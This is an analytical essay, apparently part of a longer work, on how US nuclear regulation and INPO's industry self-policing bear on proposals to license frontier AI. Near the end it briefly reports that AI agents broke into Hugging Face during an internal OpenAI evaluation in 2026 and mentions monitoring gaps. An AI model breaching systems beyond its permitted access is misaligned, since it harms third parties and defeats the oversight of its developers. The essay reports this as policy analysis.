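Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training of a dangerous model, roughly as nuclear regulators can block a reactor. American history only partly supports the comparison's assumptions that states took this power because they would not trust companies with a dangerous machine, and that the arrangement worked. The federal government controlled nuclear technology before any company did, and for twenty years one agency both wrote the licensing rules and tried to persuade companies to build reactors.

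### A licence from the industry's promoter

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a near monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for military reasons, and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors if the AEC licensed them. Congress also told the AEC to encourage these companies. The agency therefore had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

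Officials were in a hurry because they feared that a rival country would get ahead, a fear that is familiar from the AI debate. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would turn to the Soviet Union if it won. American companies were much less eager, because coal was cheaper and many engineering questions were still open. To attract them, the AEC offered in 1955 to do research for them in its own laboratories, pay for some of their own research, and lend them nuclear fuel free for seven years. By August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, more than the AEC had expected.

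AI developers, by contrast, built their technology largely with investors' money and were already competing when governments began to discuss licences. Governments can more easily set conditions for companies that need the state's fuel and subsidies than for an industry that has grown without either.

The AEC wanted reactors built, and this soon affected its judgement of their safety. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit. Engineers had less experience with this design than with ordinary reactors. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there safely. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking,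 although the commissioners had not yet ruled on the application. They approved it in August by three votes to one, on condition that the applicants resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. When the governor of Michigan asked to see the experts' report, the AEC refused.

The reactor ran for several years at low power. After it reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. No radiation escaped and the public was not harmed, but the case reflects poorly on having a regulator also promote the industry.

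### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Companies also worried about paying for an accident. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, far more than they offered any other American industry but too little for a serious release of radiation near a city. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1957 that without government help his company would stop work on a plant it was building for a Chicago utility. The head of Consolidated Edison said he would not load fuel at Indian Point, near New York, without such help.

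Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million in government money per accident and capped what the companies could owe. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed sum because nobody could reliably estimate the damage, and Walker writes that Senator Clinton Anderson chose the figure "rather arbitrarily". Anderson, who was angry about the Detroit reactor, used the same law to reform licensing. It made the expert committee permanent, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

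The industry now pays for accident damage up to a cap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all owners contribute up to $165.9 million for each reactor they own. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing above that. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

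This history weakens David Sacks's argument that the fear of lawsuits gives AI companies enough reason to be careful. The reactor companies feared lawsuits and responded by threatening not to build. Congress wanted the plants, so it capped the companies' liability. A company that can lose only a fixed sum has less reason to prevent the worst accidents, which leaves more of that work to the licensing authority.

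### How a company obtains a reactor licence

The 1954 Act divided licensing into two steps, and the NRC still uses this procedure. At each step, the company must justify its application before it can proceed.

| Stage | What the company must show | Who examines the case | What the regulator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | It can build and run the plant at the chosen site "without undue risk" to the public | Regulatory staff, the expert committee and a public hearing | Construction |
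| Operating licence | The finished plant meets the safety requirements, and there is a plan to evacuate people within ten miles | Regulatory staff and the expert committee; the federal emergency agency helps test the evacuation plan | Loading fuel, or running at full power |
| Operation | The plant still complies with its licence and with any new rules | Inspectors stationed at the plant | Restarting after a shutdown |

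To get a construction permit, a company had to describe the site, the building, the safety systems and how it intended to run the plant. It did not have to settle every technical question first. Reactor designs were changing too quickly for a fixed set of standards, so the AEC accepted "reasonable assurance" that the company would settle the remaining questions in time. The commissioners knew that this was open to dispute. An owner who has spent a great deal of money on a half-built plant can be expected to press hard for permission to finish and start it.

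A construction permit did not guarantee that a plant would go into service. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its permit in 1973, but New York State refused to take part in evacuation planning, arguing that it would be impossible to evacuate Long Island after a major accident. The NRC still licensed the plant to run at low power, but the utility eventually agreed not to operate it in return for state concessions. After a similar dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the NRC decided in 1988 that it would assess a utility's own evacuation plan if a state would not cooperate, and Seabrook got its licence.

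The NRC has since added a route that combines both steps in one licence. The company must submit an essentially complete design at the start, and in return it runs less risk of building a plant it cannot use.

### The rush of the 1960s

The nearest thing to a race in civilian nuclear power began in 1963, when General Electric offered to build a complete, ready-to-run plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, less than the makers of coal plants had bid. General Electric expected to lose money on the contract but hoped it would create a market. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, interprets the offer as a sign that the company was impatient for its large bets on reactors, computers and aircraft engines to pay off. Its main rival, Westinghouse, made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped.

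The gamble worked. According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of the new generating capacity they ordered. (The American Nuclear Society puts the 1965 figure at seven.) The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) puts orders over the 12 years after the first private order at 222 gigawatts, the capacity of more than 200 large reactors.

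Reactor designs also grew larger faster than anyone could learn from operating them. Vendors argued that a bigger plant would produce cheaper electricity, so they scaled up from units of 200 megawatts or less, the only ones with an operating record. By the time Oyster Creek, designed to produce 515 megawatts, opened in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

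Larger reactors created a new danger. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and if cooling water is lost, that heat can melt the core. Experts were confident that a small reactor's containment building would hold the radioactive material even then. But a larger core produces more heat, and the vendors had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment building. Public safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

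All of this happened under licensing. The AEC made pessimistic assumptions about accidents, but it did not stop the larger reactors while it waited for better experiments. It was also short of regulatory staff, whose numbers grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970 while the caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

The vendors' race differed from the one in premise 3 because each company mainly sacrificed money to get ahead. Safety suffered as a side effect, because the companies built large plants before they had learned from small ones. Licensing did not prevent this, since the AEC, which issued the licences, also wanted the industry to grow rapidly. But licensing did give critics a place to object. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling that lasted 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed. The rules that followed contained only small changes, though the NRC's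 history calls them important.

### The split and Three Mile Island

By then the AEC had lost much of the public's trust. One critic compared its double role, promoting nuclear power and regulating it, to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". In 1974 Congress created the NRC to regulate nuclear power and gave the job of promoting it to another agency. Safety was one motive, but President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo partly because he wanted reactors licensed faster.

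The new regulator was four years old when the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the control panel did not make this clear and the crew did not realise it. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the crew reduced it to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer in the region that could be traced to the accident.

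The AEC and NRC had spent years worrying about a large pipe suddenly breaking, but a small fault, made much worse by people, destroyed the reactor. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the warning.

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny faulted both the operator, whose crew was badly prepared for such an accident, and the NRC. Longstreth and colleagues report that the commission accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and found that some of the "old AEC promotional philosophy" survived there. Dividing the AEC had not been enough to change how its staff thought. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* adds the allegation that the utility hurried the reactor into service on the last day of 1978 to secure a $40 million tax break. If that is true, the utility still had a financial reason to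 rush, despite licensing.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980. It tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and set up an office to study operating data. It kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until 1985. The operators founded INPO in 1979, and from then on both INPO and the NRC inspected plants.

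### Chernobyl and Fukushima

State control failed far more seriously in the Soviet Union. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl turned off safety systems for a test and lost control, causing an explosion that blew the top off the reactor. The reactor had no containment building to slow the release, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout.

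The Soviet state designed, owned, ran and supervised the Chernobyl plant. The accident there is therefore strong evidence that state control does not guarantee safety, and only weak evidence against licensing private companies. A government that operates a hazardous machine can hide its mistakes more easily than a company can, because it also controls the inspectors and the press. This matters for proposals to nationalise AI development, including Ivo Daalder's suggestion that the European Union buy Anthropic.

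Japan had private operators, a state regulator and a free press when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. A parliamentary inquiry held 900 hours of hearings and concluded that the disaster "could and should have been avoided", according to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*. The inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and called the accident "manmade" in the summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*. It traced the causes to how these organisations worked together, not to individuals' competence.

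Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry described the company's relationship with its regulator as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it oversaw. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the one the United States had ended in 1974.

Fukushima is a harder case for premise 4 than Chernobyl because Japan met the premise's requirements, in that companies needed licences and the state could refuse them. An AI licensing authority would face at least as much risk of capture as Japan's regulator did, since it would need to recruit experts from a handful of companies and answer to governments that want their own country to lead in AI.

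### Whether regulation made nuclear power too expensive

Other critics say that American regulators have been too strict. If safety rules make reactors so expensive and so slow to build that utilities burn coal instead, the rules may cause more deaths than they prevent. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If coal pollution kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, replacing that reactor with coal would kill about 8 to 160 people a year, and none of those deaths would be recorded as a failure of nuclear regulation.

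Licensing became slower. The NRC's history puts the average wait for a construction permit at about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Longstreth and colleagues give a steeper rise, from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to examine reactors' environmental effects much more thoroughly. Longstreth and colleagues say the ruling added about two years to the cases then before the AEC.

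Construction slowed too. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence six years later. The second received its construction permit in 1974 and its operating licence 13 years later. The Three Mile Island accident and the new rules that followed came during those 13 years.

Economic conditions changed along with the rules in those years. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* points to high interest rates and a sharp slowdown in the growth of electricity demand. A utility that needs less power has less reason to finish a plant quickly, and interest raises the cost of any delay. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at the start of construction and pays nothing back until the plant opens. At 10 per cent interest, it owes $1.77 billion after six years and $3.45 billion after 13. At 5 per cent, it would owe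 only $1.89 billion after 13 years. The lower rate would remove nearly half of the 13-year debt even with the same regulatory delay, so there is no single correct way to divide the added cost between regulation and interest rates.

Many comparisons also start from a misleading point, the cheap plants of the 1960s, some of which General Electric and Westinghouse sold at a loss. Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go* lists 14 such plants from a database by Jessica Lovering and her co-authors, who tried to estimate what each plant had cost to build rather than use the contract price. Using contract prices would make the later rise in costs look steeper than it was.

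AIER (2026), a free-market institute, criticises "activist" regulation but also argues that government subsidies encouraged too many designs and too rapid an increase in size, which contributed to the cost and construction failures of the 1970s. If so, part of the expense came from rushed development rather than from regulation. Utilities also placed no new reactor orders after 1978, so ordering had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

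A second wave of orders failed for similarly mixed reasons. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but construction started on four. Longstreth and colleagues blame the recession, cheap shale gas, a shortage of skilled workers and suppliers, and new security and regulatory requirements.

The best evidence of needless regulation comes from inspections of plants already running. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, consultants found that the NRC's written rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Forty-one per cent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with NRC requests. The utilities had an interest in these findings, but in 1997 the NRC's own inspector general also found that strict enforcement had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety.

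In the same year, Congress's auditors criticised the NRC for letting some plants decline without making them correct their faults. Both criticisms could be right, because a regulator that spends its time on paperwork may overlook a failing plant. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed. Two years later the NRC began grading each problem by its importance for safety and basing its response on the grade. The industry praised the new system, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had often criticised nuclear power.

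Existing American nuclear plants produced more under stricter oversight. In the 1980s the country's reactors ran just over 60 per cent of the time, less than those in France, Japan or Germany. By 2000 they had begun to pass 90 per cent. This shows that close supervision and high output are compatible, but it does not prove that strict rules caused the improvement, since Longstreth and colleagues give much of the credit to the utilities.

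Critics who say nuclear power was over-regulated are therefore partly right. Rules and reviews made new reactors slower and more expensive to build, and some of the work they required did little for safety. But the evidence does not show that regulation by itself made nuclear power scarce. Most of the specific complaints are about duplicated reviews, excessive detail and poor inspection, which a state could avoid while still requiring a licence.

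### The reforms since 2025

The American government now largely accepts the critics' case. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to change its mission statement so that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, accusing the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" and of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks". He gave it 18 months, until November 2026, to revise all its regulations. He also ordered deadlines for licensing decisions, staff cuts outside reactor licensing and a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already approved.

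The NRC has since begun or completed more than 25 new sets of rules. In March 2026, after six years of work, it issued a licensing procedure for advanced reactors, and on 1 July it proposed what it called the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades. It has also been reorganising its offices. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* describes a surge of licence applications, so the agency is changing its procedures while its workload rises, much as the AEC had to do in the 1960s.

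Some supporters of nuclear power worry that the changes may go too far. The president has dismissed an NRC commissioner, and staff from the Department of Government Efficiency have worked inside the agency. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who favours nuclear energy, fears that this will weaken public support for nuclear power. Longstreth and colleagues also want faster licensing, with lower fees, no mandatory hearings and an expert committee that concentrates on new designs. But they warn that too much restructuring could slow the NRC down, and that the industry's revival depends on the public believing that its regulator is independent.

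Companies still need a licence. Even a company that has built a new reactor with the Department of Energy's approval and run it successfully on a government site must show that the design meets the NRC's safety criteria before it can get a commercial licence from the NRC.

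## How the American nuclear industry inspects itself

The NRC checks that American reactor operators obey the rules, while INPO sends staff from other power companies to judge how well the operators run their plants. INPO is the strongest precedent for companies restraining one another, a possibility the argument leaves open between premises 3 and 4.

### Why the operators founded INPO

The operators founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Only one company had lost a reactor, but the whole industry lost public support, which fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science. Another accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety*, David Victor of INPO's advisory board says the companies realised that the industry was "no better than its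 worst performer", which gave each of them an interest in policing the rest. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) gives the same motive. Every company legally authorised to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had been a member continuously up to 2007.

The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title describes the companies' position. Rees draws on more than 100 interviews to describe the poor safety practices before the accident and how INPO became a powerful force for change. According to *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, he sorted most of the presidential commission's recommendations under four headings: management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. These are harder to write into a regulation than the strength of a pipe. INPO set out to grade how well plants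 were run, which the NRC had decided it could not quantify.

### What happens in a review

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. In 2007 a review team had 15 to 20 members, including reactor operators and other specialists from rival utilities, a senior industry executive as adviser, and some staff from the host company. About a third of INPO's own technical staff were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. Utilities lent more than 600 other people for short assignments in 2006.

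The team examines operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. It also examines matters that no single department controls, such as whether staff put safety first and whether managers learn from mistakes. It watches the control room crew handle emergencies in a simulator and, where possible, observes the plant refuelling or starting up. For technical problems such as worn steam generators, INPO sends smaller groups of specialists, who typically prepare for a week and spend a week at the plant.

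A full review ends with a meeting at which the team gives its findings to the utility's chief executive. The findings include a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced). INPO began giving overall assessments of this kind in 1983 because chief executives wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with its standards. The team may also pass on suspicions that it cannot yet document. The company has to commit to specific repairs or changes, and the next team checks whether they worked.

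INPO has since made the reviews less uniform. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), part of which INPO wrote, says that teams of 18 to 25 experts still carry out full reviews under the World Association of Nuclear Operators, a global counterpart founded after Chernobyl. Between full reviews, at the two-year mark, INPO sends a core team of four and adds people if the plant's performance calls for it. It also monitors each plant's operating data continuously. This puts more inspectors at plants with known problems, but a small team is more likely to overlook a fault at a plant whose figures look good.

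INPO also collects reports of faults and near misses, more than 2,000 a year by 2007, and circulates the lessons. Nobody had done this before Three Mile Island. In one later case, a plant found a damaged cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, and other plants were able to inspect their own generators before any failed.

### What INPO can do to a company that ignores it

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. If a member refuses to deal with a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never done so.

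Suspension from INPO would hurt a utility mainly because it could make insurance hard to get. The operators insure one another's plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they have authorised to check INPO's reviews for anything that might make a plant uninsurable.

The NRC poses a stronger threat. INPO normally keeps its dealings with a member private, but if it learns of a defect that federal rules require the utility to report, it must make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), write that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

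### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the utility's board on 11 January 1988. He marked it "private and confidential", but the utility's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found that performance was declining and told the chief executive they were worried about standards and "culture". A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO sent another letter because the company's managers were so defensive at the closing meeting. In April 1986, after staff mishandled the reactor's control rods, Pate met privately with the chief executive and the chief operating officer in Philadelphia. The NRC was also pressing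 the company, and its staff criticised managers' lack of involvement that June. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive in November. INPO's review that autumn found some improvement and improved the grade from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, explains that the agency was told that month, and confirmed, that operators had slept on duty and sometimes left the control room unattended. The company's own investigation produced allegations against nearly every control room operator. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

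INPO had identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but it does not seem to have known about the sleeping. Pate's chronology first mentions the sleeping in connection with the NRC's order, and INPO had raised the plant's grade only months before that order.

Even with both reactors idle, the company's leaders blamed bad operators at one plant. At the chief executive's request, INPO had formed a panel from other companies, which told the leaders that headquarters was also at fault. In August Pate told the board's committee that the company's approach was "unlikely to change noticeably". INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 after its September review. When INPO presented more criticism in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

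Pate's January letter repeated the complaint to the directors. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group, links his departure to INPO's criticism of the plant as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". In April the company gave the NRC a much fuller corrective plan, which included new managers. The NRC later wrote that this had taken "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". In August the NRC imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

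INPO's private pressure had not been enough to make Philadelphia Electric change. The company took INPO's warnings more seriously once the NRC had closed the plant and it needed permission to restart. Nobody can say how much of the change in 1988 Pate's letter caused, because the directors were facing the NRC's objections at the same time. But INPO and the NRC had reached much the same diagnosis. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed plant and corporate managers, as well as inattentive operators, for the conditions that led to the shutdown.

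### The record since 1980

American reactors have become far more reliable since INPO began work. Their output rose from just over 60 per cent of the maximum to about 90, though it had reached only 72 per cent by 1990, according to INPO's figures. The median number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (most of a year) fell from 7.3 in 1980 to 1.2 in 1990 and zero in 2006. Worker injuries fell by about nine tenths. By 2007 INPO had not given any plant a 5, its worst rating, for over a decade. The NRC, which rates reactors separately, put 90 of the country's 95 in its top category for 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

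It is much harder to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. The NRC also increased regulation and enforcement in the same years, which The Nation emphasises. The timing also suggests several causes, since most of the fall in shutdowns came in the 1980s and most of the rise in output in the 1990s. Jeff Place, who works at INPO, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own staff deserve "the bulk of the credit".

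The operators also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly produces no electricity to sell, so a company that prevented faults usually earned more. AI companies also benefit commercially from preventing some failures, such as crashes or embarrassing errors. But a company that delays a model to make it safer has less to sell in the meantime, so inspectors who recommended a delay would be asking for a sacrifice that INPO seldom had to ask for.

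### Davis-Besse and the secrecy of INPO's reports

Shutdowns and injuries are common enough to track, but a plant can have few of either and still be close to a serious accident. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid, a chemical in the reactor's cooling water, had eaten a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water.

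Both the NRC and INPO missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. The NRC had wanted plants of this type inspected for cracks by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. INPO had been reviewing the plant regularly, but it did not begin specialist visits to look for this kind of corrosion until 2003, even though the industry had known about such leaks since the early 1980s. Reviewers from the same industry can share its blind spots, and they may not be alarmed by a fault at another plant if they are used to seeing it at their own.

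INPO calls the discovery a defining moment for the industry and blames a lack of attention to safety culture. In response, it had managers at every American plant study the case and told plants to investigate any abnormal condition they could not readily explain, then checked that they had.

Outsiders cannot tell how often INPO catches or misses dangers, because its reviews are confidential. It encourages plants to let the NRC read the results on site, but members may not distribute the reports outside their own companies, and they avoid using them in lawsuits. The argument for secrecy is that staff will admit mistakes more freely if newspapers and opposing lawyers cannot see what they said. But secrecy also leaves people outside the industry uninformed. In January 1986, INPO told Philadelphia Electric's executives that Peach Bottom was in its lowest category, but it did not tell the people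 who lived near the plant.

INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own findings. If AI companies copied INPO but had no public regulator, the public would have to trust inspections it could not see.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without INPO's powers. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, such as having a plan to reduce waste, but set no emissions targets. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove,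 but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

Because many chemical companies did not belong to the association, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They gave more weight to chemicals that required emergency action after smaller spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year, they estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each facility's actual emissions were above or below that. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

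Members had higher emissions for their size and type to begin with, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which allowed for permanent differences between companies, found no significant effect either way, but it was a weak test because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership brought no extra improvement than that it slowed improvement. The study covered emissions but not accidents, and members may have looked worse partly because they reported more carefully.

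The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions while doing no better than companies that had promised nothing. An AI company's progress reports could mislead in the same way if the whole industry were improving for other reasons.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. A heavy polluter could join to improve its image, and any member could adopt the codes on paper and do little else. They add that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. It would also limit penalties among AI companies that agreed to pause. By 2002 the industry had added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

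### When self-regulation works, and whether AI companies qualify

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes rely on pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum in which members can change the rules. The histories of INPO and Responsible Care suggest that programmes need more than these three things. The table compares the nuclear and chemical industries with frontier AI developers.

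| Condition | Reactor operators | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure harms the others | yes | yes, as Bhopal showed | partly |
| Few companies, all of them members | 27 members in 2007, including every operator | about 160 of some 1,500 companies | few leaders, but no body that all must join |
| Outsiders can measure performance | shutdowns, output, radiation doses | toxic emissions | incidents and security, but not the risk from future models |
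| Little competition over the product | electricity is the same from every plant | companies compete | intense competition |
| A regulator can act on bad results | yes, the NRC can close a plant | no regulator enforces the codes | no American regulator can halt training for safety reasons |

AI companies depend less on one another's safety than nuclear utilities do, so Akhil Bhardwaj's argument in Live Science that one AI company's accident could ruin them all is only partly right. After Three Mile Island, the NRC suspended new operating licences for the whole industry, but no authority made OpenAI's rivals pause after the attack on Hugging Face. A smaller accident may even help competitors, since customers can change AI supplier more easily than most households could change power company in 1979.

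The small number of leading AI developers is more encouraging. Victor notes in the Los Angeles Times that a handful of companies could cover most of the frontier market. The difficulty would be getting newcomers to join, which is now a problem for INPO too. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several companies developing new reactors are reluctant to join, although the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that one has. A reactor company that stays out still needs a licence from the NRC, but an AI company that refused to join an industry body could keep training models.

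Competition is the most serious obstacle. INPO survived the deregulation of electricity markets because a utility can share what it has learned about a faulty generator while keeping its costs and sales plans to itself. In AI, safety information is much harder to separate from trade secrets. An inspector who wants to know why a model misbehaves may need to see how the company trained it, which is what rivals most want to know. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend key employees to inspect other companies, as utilities do. He suggests that a joint body hire its own engineers and pay them well. That would protect secrets better, but the inspectors would gradually lose the current experience that makes INPO's borrowed staff useful.

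An AI body would also lack the kind of support that the NRC gave INPO at Peach Bottom. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, describe the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company for ignoring its peers. Victor told KPBS that similar pressure led electricity companies to set up a system to keep the grid reliable after a huge blackout in the north-eastern United States, because they expected stricter government rules otherwise. AI companies face no credible threat of that kind, so he expects the fear of lawsuits to supply some of the pressure instead.

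Victor also separates the risk of operating a technology from the risk of inventing one, and says the nuclear experience is mostly about operation. INPO's reviewers judge how people run reactors whose designs the NRC has already examined. A similar body could help AI companies, because several of the 2026 incidents involved badly configured test environments or gaps in monitoring, which experienced engineers from another company could look for. Its inspectors would have far less experience to draw on in judging whether a company should train a much more powerful model, since none of them would have run one.

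## What licensing frontier AI would require

INPO's inspectors could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. Premise 4 is that the state must supply the same power over AI through licensing. Whether a licence would work depends on its terms, which must specify the activity that needs permission, the systems covered, the evidence a developer must provide, the standard that evidence must meet, and when the authority can revoke permission.

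### The demand for a barrier

After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Russell told NDTV that slowing down was the wrong idea, like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted governments to set "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI system, so that a developer would first have to demonstrate that its system had the necessary safety properties. He said aeroplanes and medicines already face such requirements. He thought Amodei was asking for the same thing, and in November Amodei did ask for regulators who could block a model's training or release.

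In October, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published a more detailed demand in an essay asking Congress to postpone Anthropic's public share sale, and that of any other frontier developer, until a federal licence exists. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, insurance scaled to plausible harms, and a power to pause training that no contract could override. That last condition matters because Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. The essay argues that once pension funds hold the shares, millions of investors will also have a reason to oppose a pause.

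Its main argument concerns limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that a company can pay for the harm it does. Nobody can pay for an extinction, so the state has to act beforehand. This is a good argument for prevention, but the insurance condition has a poor precedent. Reactor companies could not buy enough cover in 1957, and Congress capped their liability so they would build anyway. If insurers refused to cover an AI catastrophe, Congress would again have to choose between a liability cap and a ban.

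The idea of licensing frontier models predates these demands. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce both, with licensing as one option. They also named three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate, each of which makes some part of a licence harder to write: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot easily prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and models spread quickly.

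### Choosing the activity

A reactor becomes dangerous when its operator loads the fuel and starts it, so a regulator can wait until the plant is finished before deciding whether it may run. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI evaluation. A licence that applied only to release would not have covered that evaluation.

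Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

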